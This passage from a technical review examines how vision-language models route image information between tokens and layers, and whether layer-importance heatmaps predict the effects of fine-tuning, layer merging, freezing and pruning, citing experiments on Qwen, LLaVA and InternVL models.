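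For relations, patching the image tokens worked in early layers but stopped working after the middle of the network, where patching the question tokens began to work. The information had moved from the image tokens to the question tokens. For recognition, patching the question tokens had no effect at any layer.

When the prompt listed the possible answers, however, recognition relied partly on the question's tokens, although accuracy stayed about the same. Rewording the question without adding options did not change the main route. Most questions behind the published heatmaps are multiple choice, so the heatmaps for recognition may reflect a route the model uses less when it is given no options.

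The same routing pattern appeared in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL and in InternVL3.5-4B. LLaVA-1.5-7B was similar, except that it used the question's tokens for localisation even with shapes.

### Blocking a route that the model normally uses

Salazar and colleagues then blocked each connection at every layer of Qwen3-VL-4B. If the model gets its answer in recognition tasks directly from the image tokens, accuracy should fall sharply when the last token can't attend to them. The middle three columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points. The last column gives accuracy in a different test, where the model was given random noise instead of the picture but received the question's token vectors from a run on the real picture.

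| Task and images | Image to last token blocked | Image to question blocked | Question to last token blocked | Accuracy with noise image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, shapes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| Recognition, natural | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 | 81.9% |
| Relations, shapes | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| Relations, natural | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 | 94.9% |
| Localisation, shapes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0% |
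| Localisation, natural | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 | 95.8% |

Blocking the direct route did not reduce recognition accuracy, even though patching had shown that recognition relies on it. This is possible because, as the noise test showed, the question's tokens hold enough information to identify the object, although the model doesn't normally use it while the image tokens are available. Shape recognition therefore behaves like the case in the truth table where either layer is enough. Blocking either route leaves accuracy at 100%, while removing the picture reduces it to 24.5%.

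Salazar and colleagues conclude that ablation can reveal "what models could do rather than what they normally do". A knockout tests whether the model can still do the task without a route, while patching with a second image tests which route supplies the answer when both are open. A reader who saw only the first row of the table might conclude that neither route matters for recognition.

The patching test also differs from normal operation. In an ordinary run, the image tokens and the question's tokens agree, but the experiment made them disagree. The test therefore shows only which source the model follows when the two conflict. A model could draw on both in ordinary use and still follow the stronger one whenever they disagree.

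Salazar and colleagues' knockouts also didn't block the special tokens that mark the parts of a prompt, and they suggest that visual information could pass through these. This might explain why stopping the last token from attending to the question's tokens did so little harm to relation answers. It could also help explain a result that fits their account less well. With shapes, 98% of relation answers had followed the question's tokens, but the model still got 89.5% right when those tokens could not attend to the image. Either the direct route can also serve as a backup, or the special tokens carried the information.

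Rerouting also varies between models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, blocking the direct route lowered shape recognition by only 0.5 points, but blocking the connection from the image to the question lowered it from 100% to 24.5%, the same score as without an image. That could explain why Zhang and colleagues, who studied only LLaVA models, found the route through the question essential. Many of their questions also named the possible answers, as in "wood or metal?", a format that made Qwen3-VL rely more on that route too.

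Salazar and colleagues regard the rerouting as more complete than self-repair in text-only models, which only partly makes up for the loss. The comparison is uncertain because they measured accuracy after the knockouts, while the self-repair studies measured word scores. The 5% drop in GPT-2 small's word scores might well have left its accuracy unchanged.

Their tests also covered only the choice of a single word. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, cut off access to the image at different points while models wrote longer answers. Accuracy fell if the model hadn't yet written down the visual details it needed, but losing the image mattered less once it had. A model that can do without direct access to the image for a one-word answer may therefore still need it for a longer one.

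A single-layer heatmap leaves the model even more alternatives than these knockouts did. Disabling the attention part of layer 18 blocks both routes only at that layer, so the model can still use either route at layers 17 and 19. Layer 18 could therefore score zero even if it does most of the transfer in the unaltered model.

### Benchmarks that don't need the information

Accuracy sometimes holds up because the questions are too easy to reveal the loss. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) degraded the images in VLM benchmarks and found that substantial corruption lowered accuracy only slightly, since a rough impression of the scene was often enough to answer correctly. After the object in question was painted out, models often still said confidently that it was there.

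Disabling a layer that only carries fine detail would barely change the score on such a benchmark, even though that layer could be essential for reading a distant street sign. A sensitivity of zero therefore means little unless the researcher has shown that removing the relevant detail from the picture lowers the score.

### Information that is present but unused

A model can also fail on a task when the information it needs is available throughout the network. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families with questions about pictures of animals with an abnormal number of legs. The models scored near zero, often giving the number of legs the animal normally has.

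To test whether the models had lost the information about the extra leg, the researchers redrew each picture from the image tokens at the last layer. They trained the drawing system only on ordinary photographs, so it was unlikely to add abnormal features by itself. Human judges found the abnormal number of legs in 93.4% of the drawings for one model and 97.8% for each of the other two.

Image tokens receive information only from positions at or before their own, so whatever the last layer's image tokens contain about the picture must also have been in the image tokens at all earlier layers. In this sense the number of legs is "in" the whole backbone, and finding it at a particular layer doesn't show that an ability is located there.

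But a powerful drawing system may recover information that is in a form the model can't easily use. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) applied a stricter test by training simple linear classifiers at every layer of several VLMs. The classifiers recovered text on objects and spatial position from the image tokens almost perfectly, but other properties, including colour, only weakly at any layer. Some failures in which the model seems not to use information may therefore begin with information that is hard to extract.

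Li and colleagues also tested whether models can control how much they rely on a picture. Their benchmark has 3,049 examples that contradict common knowledge, such as a purple sunflower. A model passes an example only if it ranks the right answer above the other candidate both when told to consider only the image and when told to ignore it. Six models passed 14.7% of the examples on average. When a sentence with the same content replaced the picture, they passed 43.4%.

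Almost all of the difference came from how often models followed the evidence, which they did 73.9% of the time with sentences and 45.7% with pictures. They were about equally good at ignoring sentences and pictures (69.5% and 68.9%). The sentences state the answer outright, so some of the gap may reflect the extra work of interpreting a picture.

After fine-tuning, the pass rate for pictures rose to 52.7%. The researchers used patching on the fine-tuned models to find where the models choose between the picture and prior knowledge. In the 32-layer Qwen3.5-9B, switching from the picture to prior knowledge involved layers 13 to 18. Disabling one of these layers might well lower accuracy on abnormal animals, even though the layers only influence whether the model uses the number of legs.

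Li and colleagues also steered the original models without any instruction by setting the component of the residual stream along one learned direction to a fixed value. This raised the pass rate from 14.7% to 37.7%, while steering along a random direction lowered it to 5.9%. A fixed value contains no information about the colour of a particular sunflower, so the gain suggests that the colour was already available in the model. However, the test compares only two candidate answers, so steering could raise the pass rate by making "yellow" less likely, without the model making better use of the picture.

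Removing the heads that carry evidence about the object had shown that the models need them. But when Vankadaru and DuTell amplified these heads to strengthen the use of images, the models changed to the answer in the picture for only 12 to 33% of the images they had previously overridden.

*VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) reports that models can also recognise text in an image but fail to use it to answer a question, and that recognising the text takes fewer pixels than answering. For example, a model might transcribe "Rue de Rivoli" correctly but fail to say which of two maps shows that street. Letting the model reason in writing first closes this gap, because it puts the answer into words. Heatmaps of the two tasks could look quite different even if the same layers made the lettering available for both.

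## Whether the maps predict the effects of training, merging and pruning

A heatmap records how one intervention affected performance on one set of questions. If a layer contributes to reading text, then training only that layer, copying it into another model or removing it to save computation should also affect text reading. These predictions are a stronger test of the layer's role than the map itself because they can fail even when the map is accurate. Suppose zeroing layer 12 lowers the text-reading score only because it disturbs later layers. The loss would recur on new questions, but there would be no reason to expect training layer 12 to improve reading.

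Success at the layer a map picks isn't enough to confirm the map. *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the 2023 study in which causal tracing failed to show which layer to edit, notes that many researchers had checked their maps by editing the suggested location and seeing whether the behaviour changed. That check doesn't show whether edits work better where the localisation is stronger, whether the edit has to be made there, or whether another layer would have worked better. The title of a 2025 paper poses the converse question, *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* If edits to unrelated layers work equally well, a successful edit is weak evidence of location. A fair test therefore needs a comparison with layers that the map did not pick.

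### Training only the matching layers

Shi and colleagues made this comparison in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where they had used token swaps to class 12 of the 28 layers as sensitive for counting. They then trained the model on spatial questions with LoRA's small added matrices in all layers, only in the counting-sensitive layers, or only in the rest, and did the same with the 3B model. They chose the layers without using the spatial training data or the test questions.

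The table gives accuracy on CV-Bench, its counting questions, and the average of three benchmarks unrelated to the training (ChartQA, MMMU and POPE).

| Model | Layers trained | CV-Bench | Counting | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | None | 75.0 | 68.1 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | All | 82.7 | 70.6 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Non-counting | 82.0 | 70.3 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Counting | 83.5 | 72.3 | 72.9 |
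| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 82.1 | 68.0 | 73.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | All | 84.4 | 70.9 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Non-counting | 82.7 | 69.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Counting | 85.0 | 72.6 | 75.0 |

The map predicted the effect of training well in the 7B model. Training the counting layers raised the CV-Bench score by 2.9 points, compared with 0.6 for the other layers, and both sets had about the same number of trainable parameters. In the 3B model, training the other layers produced most of the gain (7.0 points against 8.5), though they had more than twice as many trainable parameters.

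The advantage of training only the counting layers over training every layer is less certain. For the 7B model, the scores on CV-Bench's four parts average 85.5 with only the counting layers trained and 85.4 with all layers trained, a smaller gap than in the overall scores.

The counting layers were also an imperfect match for spatial training. In the 7B model, they don't include layer 18, where swaps had the greatest effect on locating objects. The non-counting layers did slightly better in both models on questions about distance, which Shi and colleagues suspected that models often answer from the text alone.

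Most of the counting layers lie in the middle of the network, and training middle layers may work well for any task. To test this, researchers could train the same layers on text-reading data. If the map is right, this should improve text reading less than training the later layers where swaps changed the word that the model read.

### Choosing training data by layer

Shi and colleagues also used layers to sort training examples. For an example with input $x$ and correct answer $y$, they calculated

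$$R_k(x,y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{image tokens up to layer } k)}{P(y \mid \text{image tokens up to layer } k-1)}$$

Suppose a model gives "Rue de Rivoli" a probability of 0.3 when it can use the image tokens up to layer 21, and 0.9 when it can use them up to layer 22. The ratio at layer 22 is then 0.9 to 0.3, or 3. If no other layer has a higher ratio, the example goes into the group for layer 22. Shi and colleagues drew equally from the groups to get a balanced training set.

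They tested this on LLaVA's set of 665,000 training examples. The abstract's figure of 98% of full performance from 20% of the data combines 99.5% on benchmarks that depend on earlier layers with 97.4% on those that depend on later ones, including text reading. A random 20% of the data retained 97.3% and 93.1%. Sorting by layer beat random selection by 2.2 and 4.3 points, and the strongest competing selection method trailed it by 0.5 and 3.4 points.

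Results were less consistent when they selected from a pool of 20 million examples. On OCRBench, random selection did slightly better with 150,000 and 250,000 examples, but much worse with 665,000 (22.8 against 34.1). Random selection had scored 33.6 with 250,000 examples, so its score fell by almost 11 points as the training set grew. Because scores can swing this much, a single comparison is weak evidence that one selection method is better than another.

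Better data selection is also indirect evidence about where a capability sits. Shi and colleagues say that a model with 0.5 billion parameters can sort the examples for a much larger one. The method needs the layer profiles to separate different kinds of question, but it doesn't need the larger model to read text at any particular layer. Sorting the examples by question type, without using layers, might work just as well.

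### Copying and freezing thirds of a network

In their study of reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues placed reasoning in the last third of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's layers. If reinforcement learning improves reasoning in those layers, copying them from the trained model into the version from before reinforcement learning should transfer the improvement.

They tried every combination of early, middle and late thirds for three published training recipes, all based on Qwen models. The reasoning test used text-only mathematics problems. In a second test, vision-to-reasoning, a problem counted as correct only if the model solved it both from the picture and from a written description of it. The table shows changes from the starting model in percentage points, calculated from the published scores. Each cell lists the recipes in the order OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and ReVisual.

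| Thirds copied | Reasoning | Vision-to-reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −5, +19, +4 | +2, +10, 0 | +5.0 |
| Middle | +2, −4, +5 | +3, +6, +4 | +2.7 |
| Late | −5, +4, +3 | +3, +4, +2 | +1.8 |
| Early and middle | 0, +4, +3 | +8, +4, +2 | +3.5 |
| Early and late | −5, +12, +7 | 0, +11, −5 | +3.3 |
| Middle and late | +3, +1, +4 | +4, +5, +3 | +3.3 |
| All | 0, +2, +7 | +6, +8, +3 | +4.3 |

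Li and colleagues emphasise that copying the middle and late thirds together improved both scores in all three recipes. No other partial combination did this, though copying the early and middle thirds improved five of the six scores and left the other unchanged. Copying only the late third, where the map locates reasoning, produced the smallest average gain.

The largest gain came from copying the early third in MMR1, which raised reasoning from 60% to 79%. The model that supplied those layers scored 62%, so the hybrid can't simply have inherited its ability. In the other two recipes, the middle third alone improved every score. The middle layers are therefore a better candidate than the late ones to carry the improvement, although the differences are small. Every score is a whole percentage, which suggests about 100 questions per test, so a 3-point gain may represent three questions.

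In a second experiment, Li and colleagues froze one third of the model during reinforcement learning. They conclude that freezing the middle or late layers removes most of the gains, but their results mostly contradict this.

| Model | Vision | Vision-to-reasoning | Reasoning | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34 | 21 | 26 | 46.5 |
| After, nothing frozen | 33 | 29 | 34 | 48.1 |
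| After, early third frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 | 48.2 |
| After, middle third frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 | 46.5 |
| After, late third frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 | 47.9 |

Freezing the late third preserved the whole gain in reasoning and three quarters of the gain in vision-to-reasoning. Freezing the middle third led to a larger gain in reasoning than freezing nothing. The clearest support for their conclusion comes from MathVista, where freezing the middle third removed a gain of 1.6 points.

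Even if the late layers do most of the reasoning, freezing them might lead training to improve other layers instead, much as a model can reroute information when an experimenter blocks its usual path. Freezing therefore tests whether the improvement has to happen in the late layers, but doesn't show where it normally happens.

### The layers a model needs and the layers that change

If heatmaps predicted where training acts, the layers that a model depends on most should also be the ones that change most. Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, tested this in text-only models. They define the necessity of layer $i$ for task $t$ as the increase in loss when the model skips it:

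$$N_i = \mathcal{L}(M_{\setminus i}, t) - \mathcal{L}(M, t)$$

Plasticity is the size of the change that LoRA training on the task makes to the layer's weights:

$$P_i = \|\Delta W_i\|_F$$

This is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Abbes and colleagues ranked the layers by each measure and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings. For $L$ layers without ties, this is

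$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{L(L^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between layer $i$'s two ranks. Suppose five layers rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for necessity and 4, 5, 3, 2, 1 for plasticity. The squared differences add up to 38, which gives a correlation of −0.9.

The average correlation across tasks between a layer's necessity and how much its weights changed in training was negative in every transformer tested with up to 14 billion parameters. The most necessary layers were near the input, while the weights changed most near the output. Much of the necessity came from the first layer, but the correlation stayed negative without it. It was also negative in each transformer retrained with all weights free to change.

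In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation was close to zero. These models still depended most on their early layers, but training also changed some of those layers substantially. The correlation was mostly positive in Mamba-style models, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention, so the two measures don't conflict in every deep network.

These results don't contradict the benefit that Shi and colleagues found from training the counting layers. Token swapping shows where an answer draws on the picture, but it doesn't measure the loss caused by skipping a layer. A large change in the weights also doesn't necessarily mean a large improvement. When Abbes and colleagues trained only six layers of transformers on two tasks in succession, the models forgot more of the first task if those layers were the most plastic than if they were the least.

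Two rankings can disagree even when both are based on removing layers. In transformers, the ranking from *TELL-TALE*, which removes layers according to task accuracy, resembled the plasticity ranking more than the necessity ranking. Layers may therefore rank differently in a heatmap of accuracy than in one of loss.

The pattern may also differ in VLMs. Li and colleagues found that the weights of their Qwen-based models changed most in the middle layers, during both supervised training and the reinforcement learning that followed.

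### Bypassing the processing of image tokens

Chowdhury and colleagues used their mean-patching sweeps to decide where a model could do without processing its image tokens. They accepted the patched layers as safe while accuracy on 100 validation questions satisfied

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{patched}} \ge (1-\tau)\,\text{Acc}_{\text{unaltered}}$$

where $\tau$ is the tolerated loss. On new questions, the model then used stored averages in the safe layers at both ends and skipped the calculations that they replaced.

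With a tolerance of 3%, two Qwen2.5-VL models and two LLaVA-Next models kept about 94% of their accuracy on average with 55% fewer operations, but the time per question fell by only 22%. The test shows that the layer selection carries over to new questions. It doesn't show that the selection predicts the effects of a different intervention, because the test used mean patching both to choose the layers and to replace their output.

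The average loss was about twice the tolerance. One possible reason is that each sweep tested only one end of the network, while the final model used averages at both. The model may be able to do without either end, but not both. The validation sets were also small. For a model with 75% accuracy, a 3% tolerance is about two questions in 100.

Text reading suffered more than most tasks. The table gives accuracy on TextVQA.

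| Model | Unaltered | 1% tolerance | 3% tolerance | 5% tolerance | Operations saved at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 77.3% | 76.7% | 72.5% | 18.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.7% | 71.0% | 63.9% | 63.8% | 17% |
| LLaVA-Next 7B | 60.1% | 53.4% | 52.4% | 45.4% | 44% |
| LLaVA-Next 13B | 62.2% | 61.3% | 56.4% | 56.0% | 40% |

The collapse of Qwen2.5-VL-3B at 5% may partly be a reporting error, because the paper lists the same number of operations at 3% and 5%. A looser tolerance can only add safe layers, so an equal count implies the same layers, which should give the same accuracy. The model also collapsed on POPE, where the number of operations did fall. Its accuracy there dropped from 85.8% at 3% to 52.6% at 5%, close to guessing on yes-or-no questions.

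Chowdhury and colleagues trained LLaVA-Next 7B on just 100 examples with the averages in place, and its TextVQA score at 3% rose from 52.4% to 58.9%, close to the original 60.1%. The bypassed processing had helped the original model to read, but the model could learn to read almost as well without it.

The map also may not be the best way to save computation. FastV, an existing method that discards image tokens receiving little attention, scored 59.6% on TextVQA with LLaVA-Next 7B, using slightly fewer operations than the 3% version. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B it scored 76.5% with about a third fewer operations.

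### Choosing layers without measuring accuracy

Some methods look for dispensable layers without checking whether the model's answers are right. If they chose the same layers as a heatmap, this would suggest that both detect something real about the network. Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra (2026), in *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models through Domain-Aware Layer Selection*, measured how little each layer changes the vectors that pass through it. For a vector $h$ before the layer and $h'$ after it, their measure is the cosine similarity

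$$\frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}$$

averaged over all tokens. A value near 1 means that the layer hardly changes the vector's direction. They ranked layers separately on mathematical and non-mathematical prompts, removed those with the highest similarity, and briefly fine-tuned each pruned model. As a comparison, they used CKA, which measures how similarly two neighbouring layers represent a set of tasks.

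Khaki and colleagues report that fine-tuning alone cut the unpruned 2B model's ChartQA score from 79.7% to 32.6%, so the table compares each pruned model with an unpruned model that had the same fine-tuning. It shows changes in percentage points after removing 10% of the eligible layers (only two or three layers). Snapask contains photographs of mathematics homework, and NuminaMath contains competition problems.

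| Model and test | Mathematical ranking | Non-mathematical ranking | CKA | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, Snapask | −4.7 | −8.1 | −16.9 | −15.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, NuminaMath | −8.4 | −12.7 | −22.1 | −20.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, ScienceQA | +0.4 | −0.5 | −13.7 | −17.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, Snapask | −9.1 | −11.4 | −4.7 | −7.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, NuminaMath | −11.7 | −8.6 | −1.6 | −7.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, ScienceQA | −0.3 | −1.7 | −7.0 | −7.2 |

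Pruning layers by the mathematical ranking preserved mathematics performance best in the 2B model, but in the 4B model it did worse than random removal on both mathematics tests. Of the two similarity measures, the mathematical ranking removed mostly late layers and CKA removed mostly early ones.

The 4B results fit the idea that mathematics depends on late layers. Removing late layers hurt mathematics and spared ScienceQA, while removing the early layers chosen by CKA hurt ScienceQA more than mathematics. The 2B results don't fit this pattern, because removing early layers was much more harmful on all three tests.

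A layer can change a vector's direction very little and still matter. If it adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to one of length 100, the cosine similarity is

$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{100^2+10^2}} \approx 0.995$$

The layer looks almost redundant, but its small addition could determine whether the model answers A or B.

Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Skip-It?*, examine when small changes do imply that a layer is dispensable. Their measure is cosine distance, or one minus the similarity. They prove that if the expected distance between the vectors at two neighbouring layers is below $\epsilon/2$, the best possible predictions from the two differ by an expected squared amount of less than

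$$2(\alpha^2+\beta^2)\,\epsilon$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ limit how sharply the best prediction can change as each vector changes. If both are 5 and the distance is just under 0.007, the bound is about 1.4, which guarantees nothing for an outcome between 0 and 1. The theorem also concerns ideal predictions, not what a trained model does after an experimenter alters it.

Hartman and colleagues tested the measure on real models by keeping the image tokens out of the first layers and inserting them at a later layer. The table shows the distance at layer 4 on general visual questions and the change in accuracy when the image tokens were inserted there.

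| Model | Cosine distance | General questions | Text and documents | Multimodal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.025 | −1.1 | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.025 | −0.3 | −1.4 | +0.2 |
| LLaVA-Next 7B | 0.006 | −4.9 | −16.3 | −13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.032 | −23.6 | −9.4 | −22.5 |

In LLaVA-1.5, low distance went with small accuracy losses. LLaVA-Next had the lowest distance but lost much more accuracy, especially on text. Hartman and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy depends on the model and the task. These results also show that no single distance threshold works for every model.

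Late insertion removes more than mean patching does, because mean patching keeps each layer's average contribution. This may explain why late insertion caused large losses in Qwen2.5-VL, even though Chowdhury and colleagues could often patch the early layers of this family safely.

For the last layers, Hartman and colleagues used attention from the answer to the image tokens as their guide, but it was misleading in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When they removed the image tokens after layer 20, accuracy fell most on multimodal reasoning, by 6.0 points, although attention to the image was lowest there. Accuracy on general questions, where attention was highest, fell by only 2.1 points.

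Scores on text and document questions fell by 2.9 points in the same test, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Shi and colleagues. When they dropped the image tokens from the last eight layers of this model, its TextVQA score fell from 82.8% to 15.3%. Both teams used TextVQA and OCRBench, so different benchmarks can't easily explain the gap. The two implementations probably remove different information.

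### Uses with the best support

The best-supported use of a map is to apply the intervention that produced it to new questions of the same kind. Chowdhury and colleagues do this with their bypass in Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-Next, although the reservation about text reading applies. The evidence for using a map to choose which layers to train is good only for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and weaker for the 3B version. For reinforcement learning, the merging results favour the middle layers, not the late ones where reasoning appeared on the map.

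None of these experiments started from a heatmap like those Liu and colleagues made by zeroing attention. Their TaLo method disables one layer per task, so it tests such a heatmap only on the operation that produced it. To test directly whether a heatmap predicts the effects of training, one could choose a task where zeroing one layer clearly hurts performance, train only that layer, and compare the gain with the gain from training an equally large layer that the heatmap marks as unimportant.
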